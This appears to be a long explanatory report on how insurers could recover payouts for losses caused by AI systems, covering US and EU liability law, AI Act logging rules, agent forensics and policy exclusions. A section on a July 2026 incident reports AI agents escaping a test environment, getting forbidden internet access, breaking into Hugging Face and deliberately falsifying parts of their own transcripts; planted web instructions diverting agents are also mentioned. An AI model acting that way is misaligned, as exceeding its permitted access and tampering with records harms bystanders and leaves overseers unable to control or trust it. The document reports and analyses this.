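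A deployer may be unable to pass on the whole cost of a discrimination claim, even under a generous contract. Federal courts have often held that a business cannot use an indemnity, a supplier's promise to cover the business's liability, to escape its own duties under civil rights law. PLUS's *Managing AI Deployment Risks* (2026), an article for professional liability insurers, applies these rulings to AI tools. It notes that some courts allow *contribution*, in which the supplier pays its share. If an employer's insurer paid $1 million over a biased hiring tool and the developer was 40% to blame, the insurer might recover $400,000. The article recommends that businesses also negotiate rights to audit the tool and have it tested regularly. The results would give the insurer evidence of the developer's share.

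### Purely financial losses

In many American states, the economic loss rule prevents an insurer from getting around the contract by suing for negligence when the only harm is financial. The reasoning is that businesses can divide such risks in their contracts, and a negligence claim would let one side undo the bargain. Blackbaud invoked the rule, which would have been a serious obstacle because the customers had spent money but had no physical damage to their property. Miller did not need to decide whether the rule applied, because the insurers had failed to identify any legal duty Blackbaud owed outside the contract. Blackbaud said it had found no Delaware case recognising a general duty to protect confidential information.

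The rule usually has an exception for damage to "other property", meaning property outside the subject of the contract. It can be hard to decide what counts as other property, even in a building. In the Vermont case *Foxrock 90 Technology Drive Realty, LLC v. Bread Loaf Corporation*, Judge Teachout (2024) considered damage to a slab that was both the floor of a mezzanine and the ceiling of the refrigerated bay where the contractor had worked. An earlier case had treated damaged rooms unrelated to the contract as other property, but Teachout held that the slab did not have to be treated the same way.

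The boundary is even harder to draw for software. If a company uses an AI agent to tidy its customer database and the agent deletes the accounts, a court would have to decide whether the accounts are property and, if so, whether the contract covered them.

The rule can be harshest on people who have no contract with the developer. Suppose a deployer's agent wrongly cancels a small supplier's orders, and the supplier's insurer covers the lost income. The supplier never agreed to the developer's cap, but it has no contract to sue under, and the economic loss rule may block a negligence claim. Its insurer could have a complete log of the mistake and still have no claim against the developer.

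### Suits over AI products

As of December 2026, no insurer appears to have publicly sued an AI developer to recover money it had paid on a customer's claim. The nearest case is a suit by Nippon Life (2026), an American insurer, against OpenAI. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT gave legal assistance to a woman who had settled a disability claim with the insurer. According to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, the chatbot helped her try to reopen the case and file dozens of meritless motions. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

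Nippon Life is trying to recoup its own legal costs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) explains, so this is not subrogation. It is suing for unlicensed practice of law, interference with a contract and abuse of process, and these claims would not help an insurer that had paid for a flood or a wrong booking. OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so it cannot practise law or knowingly interfere with a contract (Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled.

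AI systems may have caused insured losses even though there are no recovery suits. Insurers may have settled privately or gone to arbitration. Some may have paid without realising that AI was involved. The head of Testudo, a company that sells AI cover, told S&P Global that many insurers do not know they could be exposed to such risks. The *Blackbaud* insurers knew whom to sue because the supplier had written to its customers about the attack. A developer whose AI agent makes scattered mistakes may never notify its customers.

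## The European Union: new product liability rules and six-month logs

The European Union has no general insurer-pays-first scheme, but it will soon make it easier to recover compensation from AI developers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

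The directive counts software as a product, a point that American law leaves unclear. Its preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, adds that software counts whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that companies providing AI systems are manufacturers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. It also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. This could cause disputes about chatbots, because a developer might describe bad medical advice as information, while the patient's health insurer would call it the output of defective software.

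The start date may also cause disputes, because developers change AI systems constantly. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. According to the new directive's preamble, a substantial modification essentially creates a new product, but a smaller update does not. An insurer may therefore need the version history to find out which law applies.

### Which losses count

The directive covers three kinds of damage:

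- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for professional purposes
- loss or corruption of data, unless someone uses the data for professional purposes.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. The preamble rules out claims based solely on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. If an AI agent books the wrong flights or wastes its user's money, the directive gives the user no claim, so the user's insurer has none to take over.

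A claim for the flood in Ruth Hale's workshop would probably also fail in the EU. Hale is a person, but the $40,000 of timber and machinery was only for the business, and the directive excludes property with no private use. If the water had ruined a neighbour's sofa, or a van the neighbour drove both to work and on holiday, the neighbour's insurer could have claimed under the directive. The directive will therefore help health and home insurers much more than business insurers.

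The new rules make small losses easier to recover. Victims no longer bear the first €500 of property damage, as they did under the old rules (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If one model of cleaning robot ruins 1,000 customers' carpets at €400 each, their insurers could now recover up to €400,000, compared with nothing before.

### What the insurer takes over

Article 5 lets anyone who has taken over an injured person's right through subrogation bring a claim, so an insurer that has paid the victim can sue the manufacturer. Such an insurer also avoids two problems that American insurers face.

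Article 15 of the new Product Liability Directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to cap what it owes an injured person, and national law cannot set a cap either. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), extends this protection to the person's legal successors, which should include an insurer. But AI developers' contractual caps can still limit claims for purely financial losses, since the directive does not cover those.

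The other problem is shared blame. In the Florida Autopilot case, an insurer that had paid $40,000 for the wrecked Tahoe could have recovered only about a third of it from Tesla. Under the directive, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim, so the Tahoe's insurer could have claimed the full $40,000 from Tesla if it proved a defect and the owner did not use the truck only for work. Tesla could then have sought a share from the driver under national law.

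The position is less certain for a deployer's liability insurer, which pays on the deployer's behalf rather than the victim's. The directive leaves contribution between the parties at fault largely to national law, so this insurer's rights may vary by country.

Germany expects motor insurers to pay victims first and then recover the money under the new rules, much as British and Korean insurers would under theirs. The German government gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. The owner's motor insurer can pay the victim and then seek the money from the carmaker and the navigation company. Germany does this by combining product liability with the existing liability of car owners, without a special Act like Britain's. Other member states could go further and set up insurance schemes for other kinds of AI, which the directive does not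 prevent.

### Which countries are ready

Each EU member state has to *transpose* a directive, which means writing it into national law. Until a country does so, an insurer generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company there. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many countries look likely to miss it.

With less than four months to go, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three member states that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had draft laws and seven were at an early stage. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany finished later. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had consulted on a draft but had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

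### Getting the evidence and doing without it

The insurer still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Article 9 helps it get evidence from the manufacturer, but the insurer first has to sue and present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document.

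The German government thinks a claimant will usually meet the plausibility test by presenting a coherent case with some concrete signs that it is right. The defendant may also have to compile a new document from data it holds. This matters for AI because outsiders may be unable to read a raw log. The law firm Reed Smith warns companies that many member states do not protect messages with in-house lawyers from disclosure. An insurer might therefore obtain a company's frank internal assessment of an accident.

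However, the German government does not seem to expect many disclosure orders. It estimates that disclosure will cost German companies a total of about €26,000 a year, which is less than a single serious dispute over an AI model could cost.

Article 9 also has two limits. In Germany, the insurer cannot use it until a lawsuit is under way, although the directive leaves any national rules on earlier disclosure in place. The insurer can also use it to get evidence only from the defendant, so an insurer suing the developer needs another way to get a log held by the deployer.

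If the evidence is missing or too hard to interpret, Article 10 lets the court presume part of the case.

| Situation | What the insurer has to show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to disclose | The defendant did not hand over evidence it had to disclose | Defect |
| Broken safety rule | The product did not meet a mandatory requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
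| Obvious malfunction | The product plainly went wrong in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| Typical damage | The product was defective, and such defects typically do this kind of damage | Causation |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. As in South Korea, it can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This *development risk defence* depends on the most advanced knowledge anyone could have obtained, not on what the developer knew, so an AI developer cannot rely on it merely because its system failed in a way that surprised it. If the manufacturer can still update the product, the test also covers what could have been discovered after the sale. Earlier complaints from other customers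 could therefore defeat the defence. Finland does not allow the defence, according to Reed Smith.

### A mower in the living room

Suppose Anna Brandt, who lives near Cologne, hires a gardening firm that uses an AI-controlled mower. In March 2029 the mower leaves the lawn, breaks through a glass door and hits a bookcase. Brandt's home insurer pays €24,000: €20,000 for the door, floor and furniture, €1,000 for recovering family photographs from a crushed hard drive, and €3,000 for cameras that Brandt uses only for paid work.

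The insurer can claim €21,000 from the mower's maker under the new rules. To claim for the cameras, it would have to prove negligence. Its adjuster's photographs of the wheel tracks and the gardener's statement that nobody was steering should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. The insurer asks for the mower's log from that afternoon, the software version, the results of tests on recognising the edge of a lawn, and any similar complaints.

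If the log shows that the mower mistook the terrace for grass, the insurer has strong evidence of a defect. If the maker has the log but disobeys the order, the court presumes a defect. It can then also presume causation, since a mower that cannot recognise the edge of a lawn will typically hit things beyond it. The maker could still rebut this, perhaps by showing that the gardener had disabled a sensor.

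These presumptions can decide whether the insurer sues at all. Say the case would cost €9,000 and the insurer has a 30% chance of winning without a presumption. Its expected recovery is €6,300, so it should drop the claim. If a presumption raises the chance to 60%, the expected recovery is €12,600 and the claim is worth bringing. (These figures ignore the German rule that the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, which makes weak claims even less attractive.)

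A win could also help with later claims. The preamble says a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Insurers could argue that this applies to every mower running the same version of the software.

### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The log may no longer exist when the court orders its disclosure. The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, sets minimum periods for keeping logs, but only for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or sort emergency patients by urgency, and some AI safety components in regulated products. Tern's heating agent and most booking agents would probably not qualify. Self-driving cars fall mainly under separate vehicle rules.

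Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the developer and deployer monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific entries, such as the start and end of each use and the database searched, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Other developers have more freedom over what to log, so a log could meet the Act's requirements and still omit the instruction or image an insurer needs.

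Article 19 requires *providers* (roughly, developers) to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is much better for an insurer than the 30 days OpenAI ordinarily keeps API logs, but far shorter than the 39 months under consideration in Britain.

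Article 73 creates another record by requiring providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for the most serious disruption. They must also investigate the incident, and they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause before telling the authorities.

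This freeze could preserve valuable evidence, but the Act gives insurers no right to the report, and a deployer's insurer might never hear of a report on the same fault at another customer's site. It is also unclear whether €24,000 of damage to a living room would count as serious harm to property.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Authorities began enforcing the Act that month, along with new transparency rules, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus delayed a core part of the Act. The logging rules now appear to start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 applies to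 the same systems, so it will have little effect before then. For at least the first year of the new liability rules, insurers will therefore have to rely on whatever logs companies choose to keep or other laws require.

Even after that, many systems will fall under only one of the two laws.

| Harm | Must companies keep logs under the AI Act? | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool unfairly rejects an applicant | Yes | No |
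| A triage system wrongly delays a patient's treatment | Yes | Yes, if the delay causes injury |
| A heating agent floods a private home | Probably not | Yes |
| A booking agent reserves the wrong dates | Probably not | No |

The AI Act aims to prevent unfair decisions as well as physical danger, while the directive compensates people mainly for injury and damaged property. An insurer recovering money under the directive can rely on both laws only where they overlap, as in the triage case.

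### Six months against three years

Even if the AI Act's logging rules cover Brandt's mower, the maker could delete the log long before the insurer's deadline to sue.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 | The mower goes on the market |
| 1 March 2029 | It damages Brandt's house |
| 1 September 2029 | The six-month minimum ends, and the maker may delete the log |
| 1 March 2032 | The three years for bringing a claim end |
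| 1 September 2038 | The ten-year limit on claims over this mower ends |

The three years start only when the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Brandt would probably know all three at once. With a subtler fault, the period could start much later. If a recall in February 2031 first revealed the defect, the injured person could sue until February 2034, almost four and a half years after the maker could delete the log. For injuries that are slow to appear, the final limit is 25 years instead of ten.

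Paying first gives the insurer an advantage here, because it learns of the accident within days and can ask the maker to save the log. But it cannot use Article 9 until it sues. Unless national law offers an earlier procedure, it has to rely on the maker's cooperation or sue within six months, perhaps before it knows whether the claim is worth pursuing.

### When the log is already gone

If the maker has lawfully deleted the log, the court probably cannot presume a defect just because the maker fails to produce it. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the German bill applies this presumption to defendants that disobey a court order. A company does not disobey by failing to hand over a file it no longer has. The insurer should be in a stronger position if it asked for the log before the maker deleted it, since many courts can draw conclusions against a party that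 destroys evidence it knows an opponent needs.

The presumption about safety rules does not fill the gap either. The preamble applies it to a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires, so a court could presume that a mower with no recorder was defective. But a mower that recorded everything correctly met this requirement, whatever the company did with the file afterwards. The outcome is less clear if the company broke the AI Act by deleting the log after two months, because the failure would be in the company's record-keeping, not in the mower.

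Obvious malfunctions, such as a mower driving through a glass door, are easier for the insurer to prove, and it hardly needs a log to do so. The maker may need the log more, because it has to rebut the presumption and has deleted evidence that might have shown that the gardener misused the mower. A maker that expects such accidents therefore has a good reason to keep logs for longer than six months.

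That reason disappears when only the log would show that something had gone wrong. Suppose Tern's heating agent had flooded a private home. Without a record of the agent's instructions, nobody could tell whether it had malfunctioned or done what the property manager asked. The developer would then benefit from having deleted the log, because the insurer could not point to an obvious malfunction.

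The insurer's last resort is the presumption for excessive difficulty. The directive says such difficulty may arise "in particular" from technical or scientific complexity, so a court might accept a missing log as another cause. The preamble says a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this test, which may conflict with the directive. But the insurer still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the missing log may have been its best evidence.

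Other records may be enough. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, including test reports, for ten years. Complaints from other customers may also survive. If 50 mowers with the same software had left their lawns, an insurer could show that a defect was likely without the log from Brandt's garden. An agent's one-off mistake would leave no such pattern. The presumptions can therefore make up for missing logs when a failure is obvious or keeps recurring, but they help much less with an isolated decision that might have been reasonable.

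### Proposals that would have gone further

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have filled some of these gaps. It dealt with fault-based claims, including some that product liability does not cover. If the provider or user of a high-risk system had refused a request for evidence, a court could have ordered its disclosure before the victim sued. The court could also have ordered steps to preserve the evidence. Insurers that had taken over a victim's claim could have requested the same orders.

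Brandt's insurer could therefore have asked a court soon after the accident to order the log preserved, and could have pursued the gardening firm if the firm held the only copy. The proposal would not have helped if someone had already lawfully deleted the log. Because it limited disclosure to high-risk systems, it would also have done little about most booking or heating agents.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a weak answer on compensation, because the Act mostly regulates how companies build, monitor and document their systems and does not give an injured person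 a general right to damages.

Andrea Bertolini, an Italian legal scholar, proposed a more thorough change in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for the European Parliament. Bertolini recommended making a single operator strictly liable to the victim for harm caused by a high-risk system. That operator would compensate the victim first and could then seek reimbursement from others in the supply chain. The victim would not have to work out whether the model, the surrounding software or the deployer's settings had caused the harm.

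With compulsory insurance for the operator, this would come close to a general insurer-pays-first scheme for high-risk AI. If the law treated the developer as the operator, the insurer could usually get the logs directly from the developer it insured. If the law treated the deployer as the operator, the insurer would again need the developer's records to recover its money, and six months might not be long enough to get them.

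## Business AI agents: what a claims file would have to contain

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes general instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. The paper sets out how insurers could cover such agents, including what evidence to collect after one goes wrong. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance services and would gain from a bigger market for them. His co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and of OpenAI and Anthropic, though not every author endorses every claim.

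An agent's mistakes are usually harder to trace than a car's. A business's agent may combine one company's model, another company's software and the business's own instructions, and may rely on other people's databases and websites. The software around the model, which engineers call *scaffolding*, passes it information and carries out its decisions.

The same agent can also behave differently from one run to the next, because a model's wording is usually partly random. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, an investigator who repeats the request 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 150 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. By then the developer may have updated or retired the model, so the investigator could be testing the wrong one.

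Some of the evidence may never have been on the business's computers. As Trout and colleagues point out, an instruction planted on someone else's web page can divert an agent, and the page may have changed or disappeared before anyone investigates, whereas the junction where a car crashed is usually still there.

### What goes in the file

An insurer can ask for good records before it sells a policy, when the customer has a reason to agree. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require logs of everything the agent receives and produces, and of its *tool calls* (commands to other software, such as an order to issue a refund). They would also require version records and a note of where the agent's data came from. The input and output logs are hard to dispute later because the agent's software makes them as events happen.

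The insurer can also compare what happened with what the business expected, using test results from before the agent went into use, the results of *red teaming* (deliberate attempts to make it fail), and a list of near misses. An adjuster could use these records to check whether the business took the precautions it had promised. Without any of them, the adjuster has to rely mostly on the policyholder's account.

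For a large claim, Trout and colleagues recommend a forensic report that covers three kinds of cause: the system's design and training, the outside conditions it encountered, and the agent's own errors in observing, reasoning or acting. Recording only that "the chatbot hallucinated" would be of little use, because bad training data, a malicious request and a badly written instruction can all produce the same false statement, and an insurer would pursue a different party for each. The report should also examine people's decisions, such as whether the business ignored warnings from its own tests.

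The first job after an accident is to stop the agent, but stopping it can destroy evidence. Trout and colleagues want insurers to have AI specialists on call who can isolate a faulty agent, return it to an earlier version or patch it. An insurer hoping to recover its money should make sure the specialists copy the faulty version first.

The paper acknowledges that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation, but recommends having the data available in case one is. A more serious difficulty is that companies may not want to know the cause. Trout and colleagues report signs that fear of liability has led companies to bury forensic findings after cyberattacks, and expect the same with AI. A business that hopes to recover its losses has less reason to hide the cause, unless it suspects its own mistake.

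Model developers and cloud companies already hold much of what an insurer needs. They may know which version of a model a business used, which tools its agent called and how often their own filters blocked its requests. Trout and colleagues propose partnerships that would let insurers track a customer's AI use, as some motor insurers track driving through a device in the car. This would save insurers from having to request logs after an accident. But the developer would be supplying evidence for claims against itself, and might ask the insurer to waive those claims in return. It would also have few records to share about customers with zero-retention contracts.

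### Blaming the model or the setup

To tell a fault in the model from a fault in the deployer's setup, Trout and colleagues suggest giving the same prompts to the model by itself, without any scaffolding. If the model makes the same mistake alone, that points towards its developer. The investigator would also check three other things:

- whether anyone had *fine-tuned* the model, meaning trained it further, on inaccurate data
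- which documents the agent had looked up
- whether its standing instructions had put inappropriate pressure on it.

This is a sensible place to start, but one run proves little when outputs vary. The investigator needs to compare how often the model fails with and without the setup, using the version that was running at the time. Even a clear result does not settle who should pay. If a developer warns customers that its model misreads one invoice in a thousand, and a business lets the model pay invoices unchecked, the business may be to blame for the model's mistake.

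### Four hundred refunds

Harrow Cycles is a fictional online shop. Its customer-service agent comes from Tern, which also made the heating agent in the flooded workshop case, and runs on a model from another company, Orrery. The agent can refund customers whose parcels are lost, but must check the courier's records first. Between Friday afternoon and Monday morning it refunds 400 customers an average of $150 each, although the courier delivered every parcel.

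Harrow cannot get the money back from the customers. Lakeside Mutual, which insures the shop against mistakes by its software, compares the refunds with the courier's records and pays Harrow $60,000. It then looks for someone from whom it can recover that payment.

| Record | What it rules in or out | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls: the agent's account issued every refund | Rules out a dishonest employee | Harrow, Tern |
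| Harrow's instructions: "check the courier first", unchanged since March | Rules out a careless instruction | Harrow, Tern |
| Courier's replies: correct for all 400 parcels | Rules out the courier | Courier, Tern |
| Customers' messages: nothing suspicious in 388; in the other 12, the agent opened a link that no longer works | Rules out trickery in all but 12 cases, worth $1,800 | Harrow has the messages, but nobody kept the pages |
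| Tern's version history: new software at 9 a.m. on Friday | Rules in Tern's update | Tern |
| Orrery's version history: new model at 1:40 p.m. on Friday | Rules in Orrery's update | Orrery, perhaps Tern |
| Orrery's tests of the new model and complaints from other customers | May show whether Orrery knew of a problem | Orrery only |

The first wrong refund came at 2 p.m., so the timing points to Orrery. To check, an investigator reruns 100 of the requests with each combination of old and new versions. The test is possible only if both companies have kept the old versions and will let the investigator use them. The next table gives the number of wrong refunds in each set of 100.

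| | Tern's old software | Tern's new software |
|---|---|---|
| Orrery's old model | 0 | 0 |
| Orrery's new model | 1 | 93 |

Neither update did much harm on its own. Tern's new software had shortened the courier's reply from "delivered" to the code "DL". The old model handled the code correctly, but the new one usually treated it as "delivery lost".

Testing the model by itself could make either company look responsible. The model would pass if the investigator typed "delivered", which would point to Tern, and fail if the investigator typed "DL", which would point to Orrery. The better questions are whether Orrery warned its customers about the new version, whether Tern could have stayed on the old one, and whether Tern ever tested its codes. Tern has some of the answers, but only Orrery knows what its own tests found.

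The answer matters a great deal to Lakeside, which has taken over Harrow's claim. Harrow has a contract with Tern but not with Orrery, and its loss is purely financial. If a court blamed only Orrery, the economic loss rule might leave Lakeside with no claim against anyone. A claim against Tern is more promising, though Tern's contract may cap the amount.

Suppose that at 2:30 p.m. on Friday another shop caught the same mistake before any money went out and reported it to Tern, which did nothing until Monday. Lakeside could use that near miss to argue that Tern was grossly negligent and that the cap should not apply. But Harrow's own records include an alert that its accounting software sent on Friday evening, after 90 wrong refunds, and that nobody read. Tern would say that Harrow could have prevented the other 310 refunds, which would cut the claim from $60,000 to $13,500.

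### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills. Hugging Face has cyber insurance, but whether its policy covers the attack depends on how the policy defines the event that triggers payment, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. No insurer appears to have said publicly that it paid. Suppose an insurer did pay for the outside investigators and for rebuilding the affected systems.

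That insurer could have checked the loss from the victim's own records. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, which it used to work out what they had reached and when. But it still did not know which model had powered the attack when it announced the break-in on 16 July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The insurer would have had nobody to pursue for repayment until then.

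To recover the money, the insurer would also have to show that OpenAI was at fault, and OpenAI held most of that evidence. The fullest outside account of those records is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

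An insurer's experts would have run into several problems with these records:

- The investigators could ask for data but could not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, and supplied a much broader set on their third visit.
- The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it.
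- Agents had deliberately falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.
- OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and would not let even its own researchers use it. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant that nobody could rerun the model to see what had gone wrong.

The falsified entries are especially worrying for insurers. In the Korean school-zone crash, the car's log was wrong by accident, but an agent that can tamper with its own log may make it unreliable when an insurer most needs it. The insurer would therefore want a second record that the agent cannot access. Hugging Face's log was such a record of what happened on its own systems, but it could not show what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

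Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR also did not examine the questions that matter most for recovery: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which bears on negligence, and how far the attackers had got, which bears on the size of the loss. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again. OpenAI would have had even less reason to invite an insurer trying to recover money from it.

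The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. An insurer that had to pay for the credits itself and had a 50% chance of winning would need a claim of more than $800,000 to cover them. It might also have trouble finding a model that would do the analysis. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an openly available model on its own computers instead.

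California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power than an insurer to demand records, but says OpenAI handed over little. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment.

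According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. An insurer could use the rest as a long list of near misses to argue that OpenAI should have expected something like the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably not see that list without a lawsuit. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

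OpenAI disputes the claim that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to its detailed technical report and the organisations it has notified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

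OpenAI reported in August that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. An insurer could cite this as evidence that OpenAI had a warning and failed to act on it. Contractual caps on AI developers' liability to their customers would probably not apply, because Hugging Face was a bystander to the test.

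Bonta wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. An insurer would not necessarily receive any of this money, and might gain more from any internal documents that became public during the case.

### Losses that insurers exclude

An insurer can pay first only if its policy covers the loss. Trout and colleagues think most of the risk from agents currently falls under *silent cover*, which is cover under older cyber and liability policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers have not charged for this risk, and some now want to exclude it.

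In August 2026, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most business customers had not checked their policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that the market has no clear standard yet and that policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

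Some of the people warning about AI exclusions have a commercial interest in the issue. Erin Kenneally, whose company provides data for pricing AI risks, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. But John Doyle, who runs the large insurance broker Marsh, also warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

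An exclusion can delay payment even when it turns out not to apply. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording. Suppose the policy on Ruth Hale's workshop had excluded losses "arising out of" AI. Lakeside could not have paid after inspecting only the pipe. It would first have wanted to know whether an agent had turned off the heating, and Hale would have had to wait while Lakeside asked Tern for the log.

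The exclusion would also change who benefits from a missing log. American insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so without the log Lakeside would probably have had to pay Hale. So a business that knows its policy excludes AI losses has a reason to keep poor records of what its agents do. If the policy covers those losses, the insurer can insist on good records and use them to recover what it paid.

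Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Three such companies account for over 80% of deployments, so one bad model could produce more claims at once than an insurer could afford. This exclusion would cause particular trouble for recovery. They designed their test for separating model faults from setup faults partly to enforce it.

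This exclusion is a reasonable way to protect an insurer from ruin, but it would require settling who was at fault before anyone got paid. Harrow would have had to wait for its $60,000 while experts argued about whether Orrery's model had misread Tern's code. The exclusion would also remove the large groups of matching claims that are most worth pursuing against a model developer. An insurer could instead cover these losses up to a fixed total and keep the option of recovering what it paid.

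Some insurers limit what they pay for AI losses. AI Directory, citing the Financial Times, describes wording from QBE under which a $5 million policy would pay only about $250,000 for *LLMjacking*, in which criminals steal a company's access to AI models and run them at its expense. Brokers expected AI limits to be around 10% of a policy's total in many cases. Such limits still let an insurer pay small claims quickly, but a business with a $2 million loss would itself have to recover most of it from the developer.

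Other companies are selling cover designed for agents. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. An insurer like this would have its own record of what an agent did, and might have stopped Harrow's agent after the first few refunds. It would still have to ask Orrery for its test results.

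## Whether the victim's insurer should pay: the economic arguments

After paying a victim, an insurer can pass the cost to its customers through higher premiums or try to recover it from the developer by proving fault. A legislature could also make developers pay regardless of fault. Who bears the cost affects what everyone pays for insurance and how much a developer saves by preventing accidents.

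### Why a policyholder might want the insurer to sue

Polinsky and Shavell (2017), in *Subrogation and the Theory of Insurance When Suits Can Be Brought*, model a person who can buy insurance against a loss and can also sue whoever caused it. In the simplest case, the best policy pays the whole loss at once and lets the insurer sue and keep whatever it wins. The policyholder benefits through a lower premium. If *a* is the yearly chance of an accident, and *p*, *R* and *C* are again the chance of success, the sum recoverable and the cost of trying, recovery lowers the premium by

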